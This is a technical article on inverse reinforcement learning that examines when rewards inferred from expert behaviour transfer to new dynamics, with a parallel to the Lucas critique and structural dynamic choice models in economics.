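In the source environment, an IRL learner doesn't need to find the one true reward, since Abbeel and Ng's guarantee didn't depend on finding it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the expert is soft-optimal, every reward that fits the expert's behaviour ranks all policies there in the same order as the true reward. If the expert is a perfect optimiser, the rewards that fit agree on which policies are best but can disagree about the rest, which matters if the learner's planner finds only a suboptimal policy.

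Some ambiguity is also harmless in a new environment. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, whatever the dynamics, so an optimal planner makes the same choices. A learner that assigns the treasure a reward of 50 instead of 1 will still go through door B after the swap. The same paper proves that positive scaling and shaping on transitions are the only changes that preserve every preference between probability distributions over runs, however the runs are produced. Within those limits, a learner can get the numbers wrong and still transfer well. One expert's behaviour in one environment is not enough to get within them. The learner needs something more, such as observations from a second environment or a justified assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

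Even the scale of the reward matters if the learner plans as a soft-optimal agent with a fixed temperature. If it overestimated the treasure's value, it would choose the right door more often and so earn more of the true reward in this building.

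## When a reward inferred from behaviour carries over

Watching one expert in one environment does not fully determine the reward, because a learner can choose one number freely for each state and still explain the expert's behaviour. If it chooses the wrong numbers, the inferred reward can lead it to act wrongly once the dynamics change. The learner can remove this ambiguity by assuming something about the reward, usually that it depends only on the state, or by watching the same expert under several different dynamics.

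### Rewards that depend only on the state

In the building with two doors, the log-policy reward for the soft-optimal expert was −0.34 for door A and −1.24 for door B. A learner that can't assign rewards to doors has to attribute this gap of 0.9 to the rooms behind them. A room's reward arrives one step later and counts for 0.9 times as much, so the treasure room must be worth 1 more than the empty one. When someone swaps the doors, this learner prefers door B.

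*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turned the idea into a practical method in 2017. Fu, Luo and Levine trained a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, and at the same time trained the learner's policy to produce moves that the classifier takes for the expert's. The classifier estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

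where f is a learned score for the move and π(a | s) is the probability of the action under the learner's current policy. Once the policy matches the expert's, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so exp(f) must equal π(a | s). If f can be any function of the state and action, it therefore ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy, which transfers no better than a clone. Fu, Luo and Levine avoided this by splitting the score in two:

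f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a state-only reward and h is a potential that accounts for the shaping. The learner keeps g and discards h. If taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the true reward depends only on the state, then g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to an added constant.

The result also needs a condition on the dynamics. Suppose the learned reward is the true one plus some shaping. Neither reward depends on the action, so the shaping can't either, and every action in a state must lead to the same expected potential. If transitions are deterministic, all the states reachable in one step from a given state must therefore have the same potential. Fu, Luo and Levine call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.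 Their decomposability condition is that all states are linked. The potential is then the same everywhere, so the shaping only adds a constant to the reward, which doesn't change which behaviour is best if every run lasts equally long.

The example with the two routes to a goal doesn't meet this condition. Its two experts behaved alike, though one lost 0.1 per step and the other lost nothing, and state-only rewards can describe both. Because the start is the only place with a choice, the behaviour reveals only one number about the reward. A learner that assumes a state-only reward still can't tell which expert it saw, or which route to take when the short one becomes less reliable.

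When outcomes are uncertain, the condition isn't strong enough. For example, an agent might move between two rooms, each with two buttons, where pressing either button sends it to one of the rooms at random. The rooms are linked, because each can lead to both, but the buttons do the same thing, so nobody could tell from the agent's choices which room it prefers. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives another counterexample and proposes a replacement condition, based on the transition probabilities averaged over the expert's actions, but the two-room example satisfies that condition too.

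Whether an expert's behaviour determines the reward depends on how the actions' transitions differ. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates a test for this from Cao and colleagues. The test subtracts each action's transition table from that of the first action and stacks the results. If constant potentials are the only ones that every difference maps to zero, a single soft-optimal expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. For the two buttons the difference is zero everywhere, so the test correctly rejects them.

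### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine first tried their method on small random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward, and a policy optimised for that reward under new dynamics was optimal. The version whose reward depended on both state and action recovered a shaped reward, and its policy did only slightly better than acting at random.

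When the maze's walls were moved between training and testing, only the agent using an inferred reward that depended on states alone reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on both states and actions led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

In the harder test, the simulated ant had to run forwards without the use of its two front legs. The table gives the average scores over five runs.

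| What the learner took to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| A copied policy (from the imitation method GAIL) | −58.8 |
| State-action reward from an older adversarial method | −44.8 |
| State-only reward from the older method | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face the right way and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. None of the other learners moved the ant forwards. This is evidence that an inferred reward can transfer where a copied policy fails. But the same training algorithm scored more than twice as much with the true reward as with the inferred one. The older method is a weak comparison, since it had also learned poorly on the undamaged ant.

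Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 in the original environment, while the version with a reward on states and actions scored 1,840. A possible reason is that designers of such tasks usually penalise large motor commands, and a state-only reward can't include that penalty directly.

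If the true reward does depend on the action, assuming a state-only reward can be worse than assuming nothing. Suppose the expert in the building still values the treasure at 1 but incurs a penalty of 1.2 for using door A. Door A is then worth 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 and door B is worth 0, so a soft-optimal expert takes door A only 43 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a state-only reward concludes that the empty room is worth a third of a point more than the treasure room. After the swap it goes through door A, incurs the penalty and enters the empty room, for a true reward of −1.2, when door B would have given it 0.9. The learner could not have detected its mistake from behaviour in the original building, because the wrong reward fits that behaviour perfectly.

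### Rewards that fail to retrain an agent

Later researchers often found that adversarial IRL transferred badly. Zhang and colleagues blame part of this on the training algorithm. Many of the later tests used soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward while training the policy. They prove that if the expert maximised the reward alone, this bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the source dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm without the bonus and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy in the target environment. In three maze transfers and two ant transfers, policies trained this way performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while those trained on rewards learned with soft actor-critic did poorly.

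Some learned rewards can't train a second agent even in the environment they came from. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, using a simulated robot arm on tasks such as closing a drawer. The learner was given the reward for the task itself and had to infer only an additional reward for how to do it. This additional reward was very simple. One version rewarded the arm for moving at a certain speed, and another rewarded motor commands of a certain total size.

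Glazer and colleagues gave adversarial IRL 60,000 demonstrations of one task with one target position. The agent trained alongside the reward learned to move as the expert did. But when they used the finished reward to train a new agent from scratch for the same task and target, the new agent did not move that way. For the speed version, the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

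A likely reason for the failure is that the reward and the policy change together during training. The classifier only has to correct the current policy's mistakes, so the final reward may give little guidance about mistakes the policy stopped making long ago. Ambiguity between rewards that fit equally well can't be the whole explanation, since such a reward should still work in its own environment.

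The learned reward transferred much better when the demonstrations were varied. When they covered one job with five target positions, the reward worked for new positions, and the arm moved at 82 to 93 per cent of the desired speed. On other jobs it reached only 20 to 50 per cent. When they covered six jobs with five positions each, the reward also worked on a new job. The arm's average speed there was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent that had only the reward for the job. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88. The robot was the same throughout, so these tests changed the task much more than the dynamics.

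### Watching the expert in a second environment

The obvious way to find out whether an expert wants the treasure or just likes door A is to swap the doors and watch again. Let D be the reward for using door A minus the reward for using door B, and let T be the reward in the treasure room minus the reward in the empty room. The logarithm of the odds that a soft-optimal expert takes door A is the difference in value between the doors. The learner observes odds of 71 to 29 before the swap and 29 to 71 after it, which gives two equations:

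original doors: D + 0.9T = 0.9

swapped doors: D − 0.9T = −0.9

The only solution is D = 0 and T = 1, so the expert doesn't care which door it takes and values the treasure room 1 more than the empty room. The first equation alone would also have allowed D = 0.9 and T = 0, which describes an expert who prefers door A and doesn't care which room it reaches.

Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough in general. The reward has to fit the behaviour in both, and if the environments differ in the right way, only a constant added to every reward is left undetermined. Their condition was hard to check, so Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent one about the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. Write I for the identity matrix, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ for the transition tables of action a in the two environments.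 For every action, the matrix has a block of rows

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

With n states, the two environments together have 2n unknown state values. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The rank cannot be higher, because no behaviour reveals the constant. The environments can even have the same dynamics if the two experts have different discount factors. The requirement is then the same as for inferring a state-only reward from a single expert.

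Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the whole reward in any environment where part of the state, such as the weather or a market price, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. A farmer who loves sunshine and one who doesn't care may farm identically, because neither can change the weather. Not knowing which kind of farmer was observed does no harm as long as the agent can't affect the weather it gets, but it would matter if the agent could move the farm. Transfer therefore doesn't always require identifying the whole reward, and Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts is good enough for a particular third environment. Knowing that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features also helps, because there are fewer numbers to find.

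A perfect optimiser's choices show which option is better, but not by how much. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recover the size of the rewards by letting the learner design the tasks. They assume that the person has the same reward function in every task, that it depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1, and that the learner can add a known reward to it. In each state, the person can either stay there, with the known reward R added, or move to a reference state worth 0. A person who stays must value the state at −R or more. The learner then changes R and repeats the task, halving the range of possible values each time. Ten demonstrations are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.001, however many states there are, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state.

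A learner that can't choose its tasks may never identify the reward, but Amin and colleagues show that it can still limit its mistakes. Their learner acts on its best guess of the reward and sees a demonstration only after doing noticeably badly. For a reward with d features and a tolerance of ε, it makes at most about 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,000. If the same task keeps coming back, one demonstration is enough for the learner to do it well, even though most of the reward remains unknown.

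### How different the environments must be

Instead of swapping the doors, suppose the second environment has a door A that leads to the treasure only 80 per cent of the time. The second equation becomes D + 0.72T = 0.72, and with exact data the solution is the same as before. But real data give only estimates of the odds. If each logarithm may be off by 0.05, the error in T can reach

| Second environment | Largest error in T |
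|---|---|
| Doors swapped | 0.06 |
| Door A fails 20 per cent of the time | 0.56 |
| Door A fails 1 per cent of the time | 11 |

In the last case, the learner could easily conclude that the expert dislikes treasure. A yes-or-no condition, like the one about rank, can't distinguish these cases.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this objection in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They construct two environments that satisfy the rank condition, yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour of both experts almost perfectly. An agent that uses this opposite reward performs badly in a third environment.

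A measure of distance can replace the condition. For each environment, the reward changes that leave the expert's behaviour the same form a flat space, like a line or a plane but usually with more dimensions. Principal angles measure how much two such spaces differ in direction. The smallest is always zero, because both spaces contain the change that adds a constant to every reward. The second-smallest shows how close the environments come to sharing another such change, and if it is zero, they share one.

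Let θ be this second angle, and suppose that under the learned reward each expert falls short of the best policy by at most e. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learner's shortfall under any other dynamics is then at most

e / (C × sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the environments, the range of possible rewards and the entropy bonus. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times larger.

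They also have a guarantee for a learner that saw only one expert. The reward it infers transfers approximately to dynamics close to the source, meaning those for which the largest principal angle is small. The guarantee requires a limit on the size of the rewards, because without one the learner could choose a very large potential, like the −100 in the treasure room that led it through the wrong door after a change of 1 per cent.

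Large constants make these guarantees very weak in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the product of just two factors in the bound is about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that the bound describes the worst case.

Their experimental results go in the direction the theory predicts. Two experts crossed a grid, one with the wind blowing north and the other with it blowing east, and each gave between a thousand and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind increased the angle between the environments and improved transfer, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions.

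### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Most methods for transfer first estimate the reward and then plan with it as if it were correct. Hao and colleagues asked in May 2026 whether it is better to do both at once. Their learner has recordings of a soft-optimal expert in the source environment and of arbitrary behaviour in the target. It settles the ambiguity in the reward by assumption, and in their experiments the assumption is that the reward for one action, giving no treatment, is known in every state. One known reward per state is exactly enough to fix one free number per state, but if the assumption is wrong, more data won't correct it.

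The two-step method solves the Bellman equation for the source, stops when the fit is good enough, and passes the estimated reward to the planner. Any remaining misfit directly affects the target's values. The joint method solves the source and target equations as one system, and Hao and colleagues prove that the misfit cancels out, apart from smaller, second-order effects. Errors in the estimated source dynamics still make both methods less accurate. With unlimited data, both reach the same answer.

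Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The source and target differed in clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The table shows the results with 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05. The third method starts from the two-step solution and learns a joint correction to it.

| | Two-step | Joint | Two-step with correction |
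|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of the policy in the target | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Squared error in the target's state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |

The joint method predicted values much more accurately, but its policy was less than 2 per cent better. At the two higher temperatures tested, the policy was better by about 4 per cent and 1 per cent. So the method helps much more with predicting how well a treatment policy will do than with finding the policy. The last column also gives a reason not to judge transfer by the accuracy of the reward. The reward in that column had nearly four times the squared error of the joint method's, but the two policies did equally well.

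### Choosing where to watch

A learner that can observe the expert in several environments has to choose which ones. Demonstrations are often harder to obtain than changes to the environment. A laboratory can easily change the friction of an object, for example, but needs a skilled person for every demonstration. Buening and colleagues proposed in 2024 to design environments in which the current estimate of the reward is likely to do worst, and found that this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than picking environments at random. They gave no guarantee of how many demonstrations the method needs.

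Villin and colleagues have since supplied one for a related method. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and first observes the expert in each one. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how much more each environment could reveal. An environment reveals a lot about some aspect of the reward if a small change in that aspect would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. The learner then picks the environment that would add the most new information, observes a demonstration there, updates its estimate and repeats the process.

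For any target environment, including one that isn't on the list, they prove that the shortfall is at most about

(constant × square of the number of learnable aspects) / (number of demonstrations) + bias

leaving out logarithms. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and it doesn't grow with the length of the list. The bias comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the target but that none of the listed environments reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce it. If the cupboard near the start of the two routes is locked in every listed environment, a million demonstrations won't show what the expert thinks of its contents. Only a list that includes an unlocked cupboard would help.

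Villin and colleagues tested the method on lists of ten random MDPs, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In the "uniformly diverse" lists, every environment was about equally different from the others, and in the "arbitrarily diverse" lists some were similar and others very different. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 environments that no method had seen. The table gives this shortfall multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

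| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
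| RIME, one copied policy from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward worked worse in a new environment than copying the actions. The classic argument for inverse reinforcement learning predicts the opposite, but the result is consistent with the theory that behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. Some rewards that explain the demonstrations just reproduce the old policy in the new environment, and others lead to a worse one.

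With several environments, IRL's shortfall on the uniformly diverse lists fell from 18 to about 3. Most of that improvement came from the variety of the demonstrations, because RIME, which copies a single policy from several environments and never infers a reward, had a shortfall of 4.91. Inferring a reward lowered it by about 2 more points. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, the choice of environments mattered more. IRL that took the environments in turn did barely better than cloning, and RIME did worse than cloning. IRL that actively chose its environments reduced the shortfall to 12.63, still more than four times the IRL figure for the uniformly diverse lists.

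In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These can still be informative, because a soft-optimal expert wanders at random in them, and the learner can infer that all the cells the expert can reach have the same reward.

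The method that did best in these tests differed slightly from the one in the theorem, which requires the opening round of demonstrations. The experiments were also small, with at most 49 states. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. Villin and colleagues show that assuming the wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model. They leave to future work larger problems, in which a neural network would have to learn the features.

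### Choosing among the rewards that still fit

A learner that can't watch the expert anywhere else or justify restricting the reward has to choose among rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well. Lazzati and Metelli study this choice in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Villin and colleagues describe both papers as selecting rewards that are robust to the ambiguity.

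Robustness can limit the damage in the building example. Suppose the learner thinks that the expert either values the treasure or likes door A, and that the right choice is worth 0.9 in both cases. After the swap, choosing door B earns 0.9 in the first case and nothing in the second, and choosing door A does the reverse. A learner that tosses a coin earns 0.45 on average in either case. That is better than risking nothing by committing to one door, but only half of what the learner would earn if it knew the true reward.

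The centroid in the second paper's title is the average of all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, within fixed limits. If the expert is a perfect optimiser that visits every state, each of these rewards consists of a value for each state, which can be positive or negative, and a penalty for each action the expert doesn't take, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum. The state values average out to zero, and every penalty averages half the maximum. The centroid is therefore 0 for the expert's action and the same negative number for every other action. This is the action-matching reward shifted by a constant, so a learner that replans with it after the swap still goes through door A, as the copied policy does. To choose door B, the learner would have to start out believing that people are more likely to want treasure than to like a particular door.

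## The same argument in economics

Economists made much the same argument decades before machine learning researchers did, and have tried to apply it for longer. They fit rules to the past behaviour of households and firms, and governments then want to know what those households and firms will do under a new government policy. The fitted rule corresponds to the copied policy in the argument for IRL, and the preferences behind it correspond to the reward.

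### Decision rules under a new policy

Jacob Marschak set out the problem in his 1953 chapter "Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction". If a firm pays a tax on every item it sells and the tax stays the same, a forecaster can predict the firm's output from its past output. If the tax is about to change for the first time, the forecaster also needs to know what the firm is trying to achieve, what its goods cost to make and what customers will pay for them. Marschak belonged to a group of economists called the Cowles Commission. According to Heckman (1999), *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, the group's lasting legacy includes the idea of "policy invariant" parameters, which stay the same when the policy changes.

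In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas made this argument against the large forecasting models of the time, which implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Those models consisted of fitted decision rules. Lucas objected that a decision rule is optimal only given what people expect to happen, and a new policy changes what they should expect. Economists call this the Lucas critique, although Lucas credited Marschak and others with much of it.

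One of Lucas's examples concerns household spending. Suppose households spend a fraction k of the income they expect to last, and save any temporary extra. An economist who sees only total income and plots spending against it will find a slope of

k × variance of lasting income / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income)

If k is 0.9 and the variances are 3 and 1, the slope is 0.675, so households seem to spend 67.5 pence of each extra pound. If the government starts giving irregular one-off rebates that raise the variance of temporary income to 3, the slope falls to 0.45, even though the households' preferences, summarised by k, haven't changed.

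Lucas stressed that the problem would remain even if economists had estimated the old rule perfectly, just as a perfect copy of the expert still goes through the wrong door after the swap. So accurate short-term forecasts are not evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Estrella and Fuhrer note that the argument depends on people being able to observe the change in policy. If they can't, they have no reason to change their forecasts, and the old rule may keep working for a while.

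The remedy was to estimate preferences and technology instead of decision rules. Heckman concluded in 1999 that this approach had a mixed record at best, and that economic data had yielded few stable parameters of this kind. An estimate can be unstable because preferences really change or because the economist inferred them using a wrong assumption, and the second problem turned out to be hard to avoid.

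### Estimating payoffs from bus engines

John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines became the classic example of estimating a reward from behaviour. Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, had to decide when to replace each bus's engine. The state is the engine's mileage, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. Keeping it brings an operating cost that depends on the mileage. Replacing it costs money but resets the mileage to zero. Rust looked for the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, then used them to predict how often Zurcher would replace engines if the price of replacement changed.

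Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model, and they call the reward a payoff. In each period, the agent sees a random addition to the payoff of each action and picks the best action overall. The economist never sees these additions. For example, Zurcher might have heard an odd noise in an engine and replaced the engine earlier than he would have based on its mileage alone.

Kang proves that if the random additions follow a standard bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel, this agent chooses each action with the same probability as a soft-optimal expert. The agent always does what is best given something the observer can't see, while the soft-optimal expert chooses partly at random, but an observer couldn't tell them apart from any recording of states and actions. Economists' theorems about these models therefore apply directly to IRL. The work by economists that Russell cited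 in 1998 belongs to this literature.

### One action as the reference

Rust showed in 1994 that the payoffs in such models are not identifiable without further assumptions, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much remains undetermined. A later theorem in machine learning describes the same gap, with one free number per state. A standard version of the bus problem has 90 mileage groups, so 90 numbers are free.

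Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, express the gap as a formula that gives every action's payoffs in terms of those of one reference action, J. Let r_a be the list of payoffs for action a in every state, p_a the list of probabilities that the agent chooses it, P_a its table of transition probabilities, and V the list of soft state values. With Gumbel additions that average zero, the derivation takes three steps:

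1. For any action a, V = r_a + γP_a V − ln p_a. The last term corrects for the fact that a isn't always the best choice.
2. For the reference action, this rearranges to V = (I − γP_J)⁻¹ (r_J − ln p_J).
3. Substituting this V into the equation for any other action gives

r_a = M_a r_J + (ln p_a − M_a ln p_J), where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

If the economist knows the discount factor, the data determine every term on the right-hand side except r_J. Fixing r_J, the reference payoffs, then determines all the other payoffs. Any other set of assumptions that is just enough to determine the payoffs fixes r_J indirectly.

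Economists usually set the reference payoffs to zero. This removes the first term, and zero seems natural when the reference action is to do nothing. It is also fairly harmless for one-off choices, where M_a is the identity matrix and only the differences between payoffs affect behaviour. In a dynamic model, though, assuming that doing nothing is worth zero in every state is a substantive claim. For example, a firm that "does nothing" after a year in business is closing down, and its payoff may not be zero because it may have machinery to sell.

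### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show what can go wrong with a simulated firm that decides each year whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9. An active firm that stays earns a profit that depends on demand, minus a fixed cost of 5.5, and a firm that leaves sells its equipment for a scrap value of 10. The discount factor is 0.95. The economist knows the profits before fixed costs, and correctly assumes that staying out pays nothing and that the other three numbers don't vary with demand. The formula then reduces to two equations:

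entry cost − 0.95 × scrap value = −0.5

fixed cost + 0.05 × scrap value = 6

There are three unknowns, so one is still free. Raising the scrap value by 1 raises the entry cost by 0.95 and lowers the fixed cost by 0.05. This is like asking the firm for a refundable deposit when it enters. The firm pays 0.95, receives 0.05 in interest every year it stays and gets 1 back when it leaves, so it has no reason to behave differently. In reinforcement learning, this deposit is called potential shaping, with a potential of −1 for being in the market.

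Researchers usually settle the matter by setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, because data on these costs are rare.

| | True | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |

All three columns fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. In the middle one, the entry cost is negative, so the firm seems to receive money for entering.

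Suppose the government now subsidises entry, either by paying the firm 0.9 or by covering 10 per cent of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so these are the same policy. The first, second and fourth rows below are for a firm that is out of the market when demand is low. The third is for an active firm when demand is medium.

| | Before the subsidy | True effect | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
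|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering, subsidy of 0.9 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entering, subsidy of 10 per cent | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying, subsidy of 10 per cent | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Change in the firm's value, subsidy of 10 per cent | – | +5.5 | −0.3 | +89.8 |

The subsidy actually makes the firm more likely to enter and less likely to stay, since coming back later is cheaper. All three sets of costs predict this correctly when the subsidy is a fixed amount. When it is a percentage of the entry cost, assuming a scrap value of zero gives every effect the wrong sign. The entry cost is then −0.5, which amounts to a reward for entering, and taking ten per cent off cuts that reward to 0.45, so the subsidy acts as a tax. Setting the fixed cost to zero makes the subsidy too large, at 11.35 instead of 0.9, and the firm appears to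 make a large profit by repeatedly entering and leaving.

### Which predictions survive

An economist can make a prediction without knowing the true reward if every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same prediction. This agrees with Marschak's advice to assume no more than the question requires. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues collect earlier results and their own for a wide range of changes. The table makes no assumption about how payoffs vary from state to state.

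| Change | Do all the rewards that fit give the same prediction? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the payoffs | Yes |
| Multiply every payoff by the same positive number | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states and other transitions alone | Yes |
| Change one action's payoffs by a percentage | No |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for a single action | No |
| Change the dynamics | Only if every M_a stays the same |

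Rust's prediction about engines falls under the percentage changes if the higher cost of replacement is expressed as a percentage increase. Rust could make the prediction because he assumed that replacement costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run. Without these assumptions, Zurcher's decisions aren't enough to support it.

Behaviour determines the difference in value between always taking action a and always taking the reference action. A known addition to the payoffs changes this difference by an amount economists can calculate, so they can predict the new behaviour without knowing the levels of the original payoffs. Even the log-policy reward, which is just the old policy written as a reward, would give the right prediction. An inferred reward therefore has an advantage over a clone when the dynamics stay the same, because nobody can add a subsidy to a list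 of action probabilities and work out the new behaviour.

When the dynamics change, the old difference is no longer enough to predict behaviour. Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, proved in 2014 that behaviour under new transition probabilities is generally not identifiable. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller later extended the result to choices among more than two actions. This is a serious problem for the argument for IRL, because people recommended inferring a reward to handle new dynamics. A wrong reward would give economists a wrong forecast of what the expert would do, and an IRL learner that plans with it would act on the mistake.

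For this firm, the error can be large. Suppose that one in ten attempts to enter the market now fails, leaving the firm outside after it has paid the entry cost. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated payoffs overstate the value of an attempt to enter by 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95. With the fixed cost set to zero, they understate it by 0.95 × 0.1 × 110 = 10.45, which is more than the true cost of entering, because the firm appears to lose the supposed deposit of 104.5 whenever an attempt fails. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki changed the dynamics in a similar model with the scrap value set to zero, and their predictions went in the wrong direction.

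Some changes in dynamics are harmless if the economist can justify an assumption about the payoffs. In the example, the firm controls whether it is in the market but not the level of demand. When Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues made all three levels of demand equally likely every year, all three sets of costs gave the same correct prediction of an 87 per cent chance of entering. The free number is a deposit for being in the market whose size doesn't depend on demand, so it still cancels out. They show that the same reasoning applies to most published studies of this kind, such as one on how fluctuating demand affects concrete makers.

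The assumption has to be true, though. If the scrap value varies with demand, so does the deposit, and a change in demand then affects the prediction. Kalouptsidi had found earlier that the scrap value of ships varies dramatically with shipping market conditions.

### Checking the zero against land prices

That finding about ships came from data on demolition prices. Outside data like this can sometimes replace an assumption, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed with American farmland. Each year, the owner of a field either plants crops or doesn't, and switching between the two has costs. In an earlier study, Scott had assumed that the switching costs were zero for any owner who didn't plant. The new study used the resale prices of fields as a measure of the value function to estimate these costs directly. A statistical test rejected the assumption that they were zero.

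The two sets of estimates agreed exactly on one prediction, the effect of a permanent 10 per cent rise in the returns to crops. Both gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57, which means that cropland would eventually grow by about 5.7 per cent. The data determine how strongly owners respond to returns, so the zeros did not affect this prediction.

The two sets of estimates gave opposite predictions for a policy resembling a tax on fertiliser. Leaving a field unplanted for a year can restore the soil and reduce the need for fertiliser, so the study modelled the tax as an extra cost of replanting, equal to a tenth of the benefit of that rest. With Scott's zeros, a year's rest seemed to make planting much more expensive. The "benefit" was therefore negative, so the tax acted as a subsidy and the predicted area of cropland grew. With the estimates based on land prices, the area shrank. Resale prices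 are an imperfect check, because using them requires assumptions about how the land market works, but they show that the sign error in the firm example can occur with real data.

### Reporting a range

Economists often lack outside data on values. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) propose that they then report a range of predicted effects instead of choosing a single reward. Their method considers every set of payoffs that fits the observed choices and satisfies some mild restrictions, and finds the largest and smallest effects these payoffs predict.

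They illustrate this with another simulated firm, which has an entry cost of 5, a scrap value of 4.5, a fixed cost of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The government pays 20 per cent of the entry cost. In the long run, this makes the firm active less often, because it leaves more readily. The economist doesn't know the three costs and adds assumptions one at a time:

- Staying out pays nothing, entry and fixed costs aren't negative, and the profits before fixed costs are known.
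- Profits are higher when demand is high. Entering costs at least one year's profit after fixed costs, but no more than the firm could expect to earn by staying forever.
- The scrap value doesn't depend on demand.

| Assumptions | Change in the chance of being active (percentage points) | Change in the firm's value |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −6.4 | +0.95 |
| Costs not negative | −12.4 to 0 | 0 to +1.82 |
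| Limits on profits and entry costs added | −12.4 to −3.4 | +0.45 to +1.82 |
| Constant scrap value added | −12.4 to −4.2 | +0.64 to +1.82 |

The first assumptions rule out an increase in the firm's activity, and the limits on profits and entry costs show that it falls. These limits also rule out the usual shortcut of setting the scrap value to zero. The entry cost would then have to be 0.95 to fit the firm's behaviour, and the firm would earn 1.05 a year after fixed costs even when demand was low. It would recover its entry cost within a year, which the limits do not allow.

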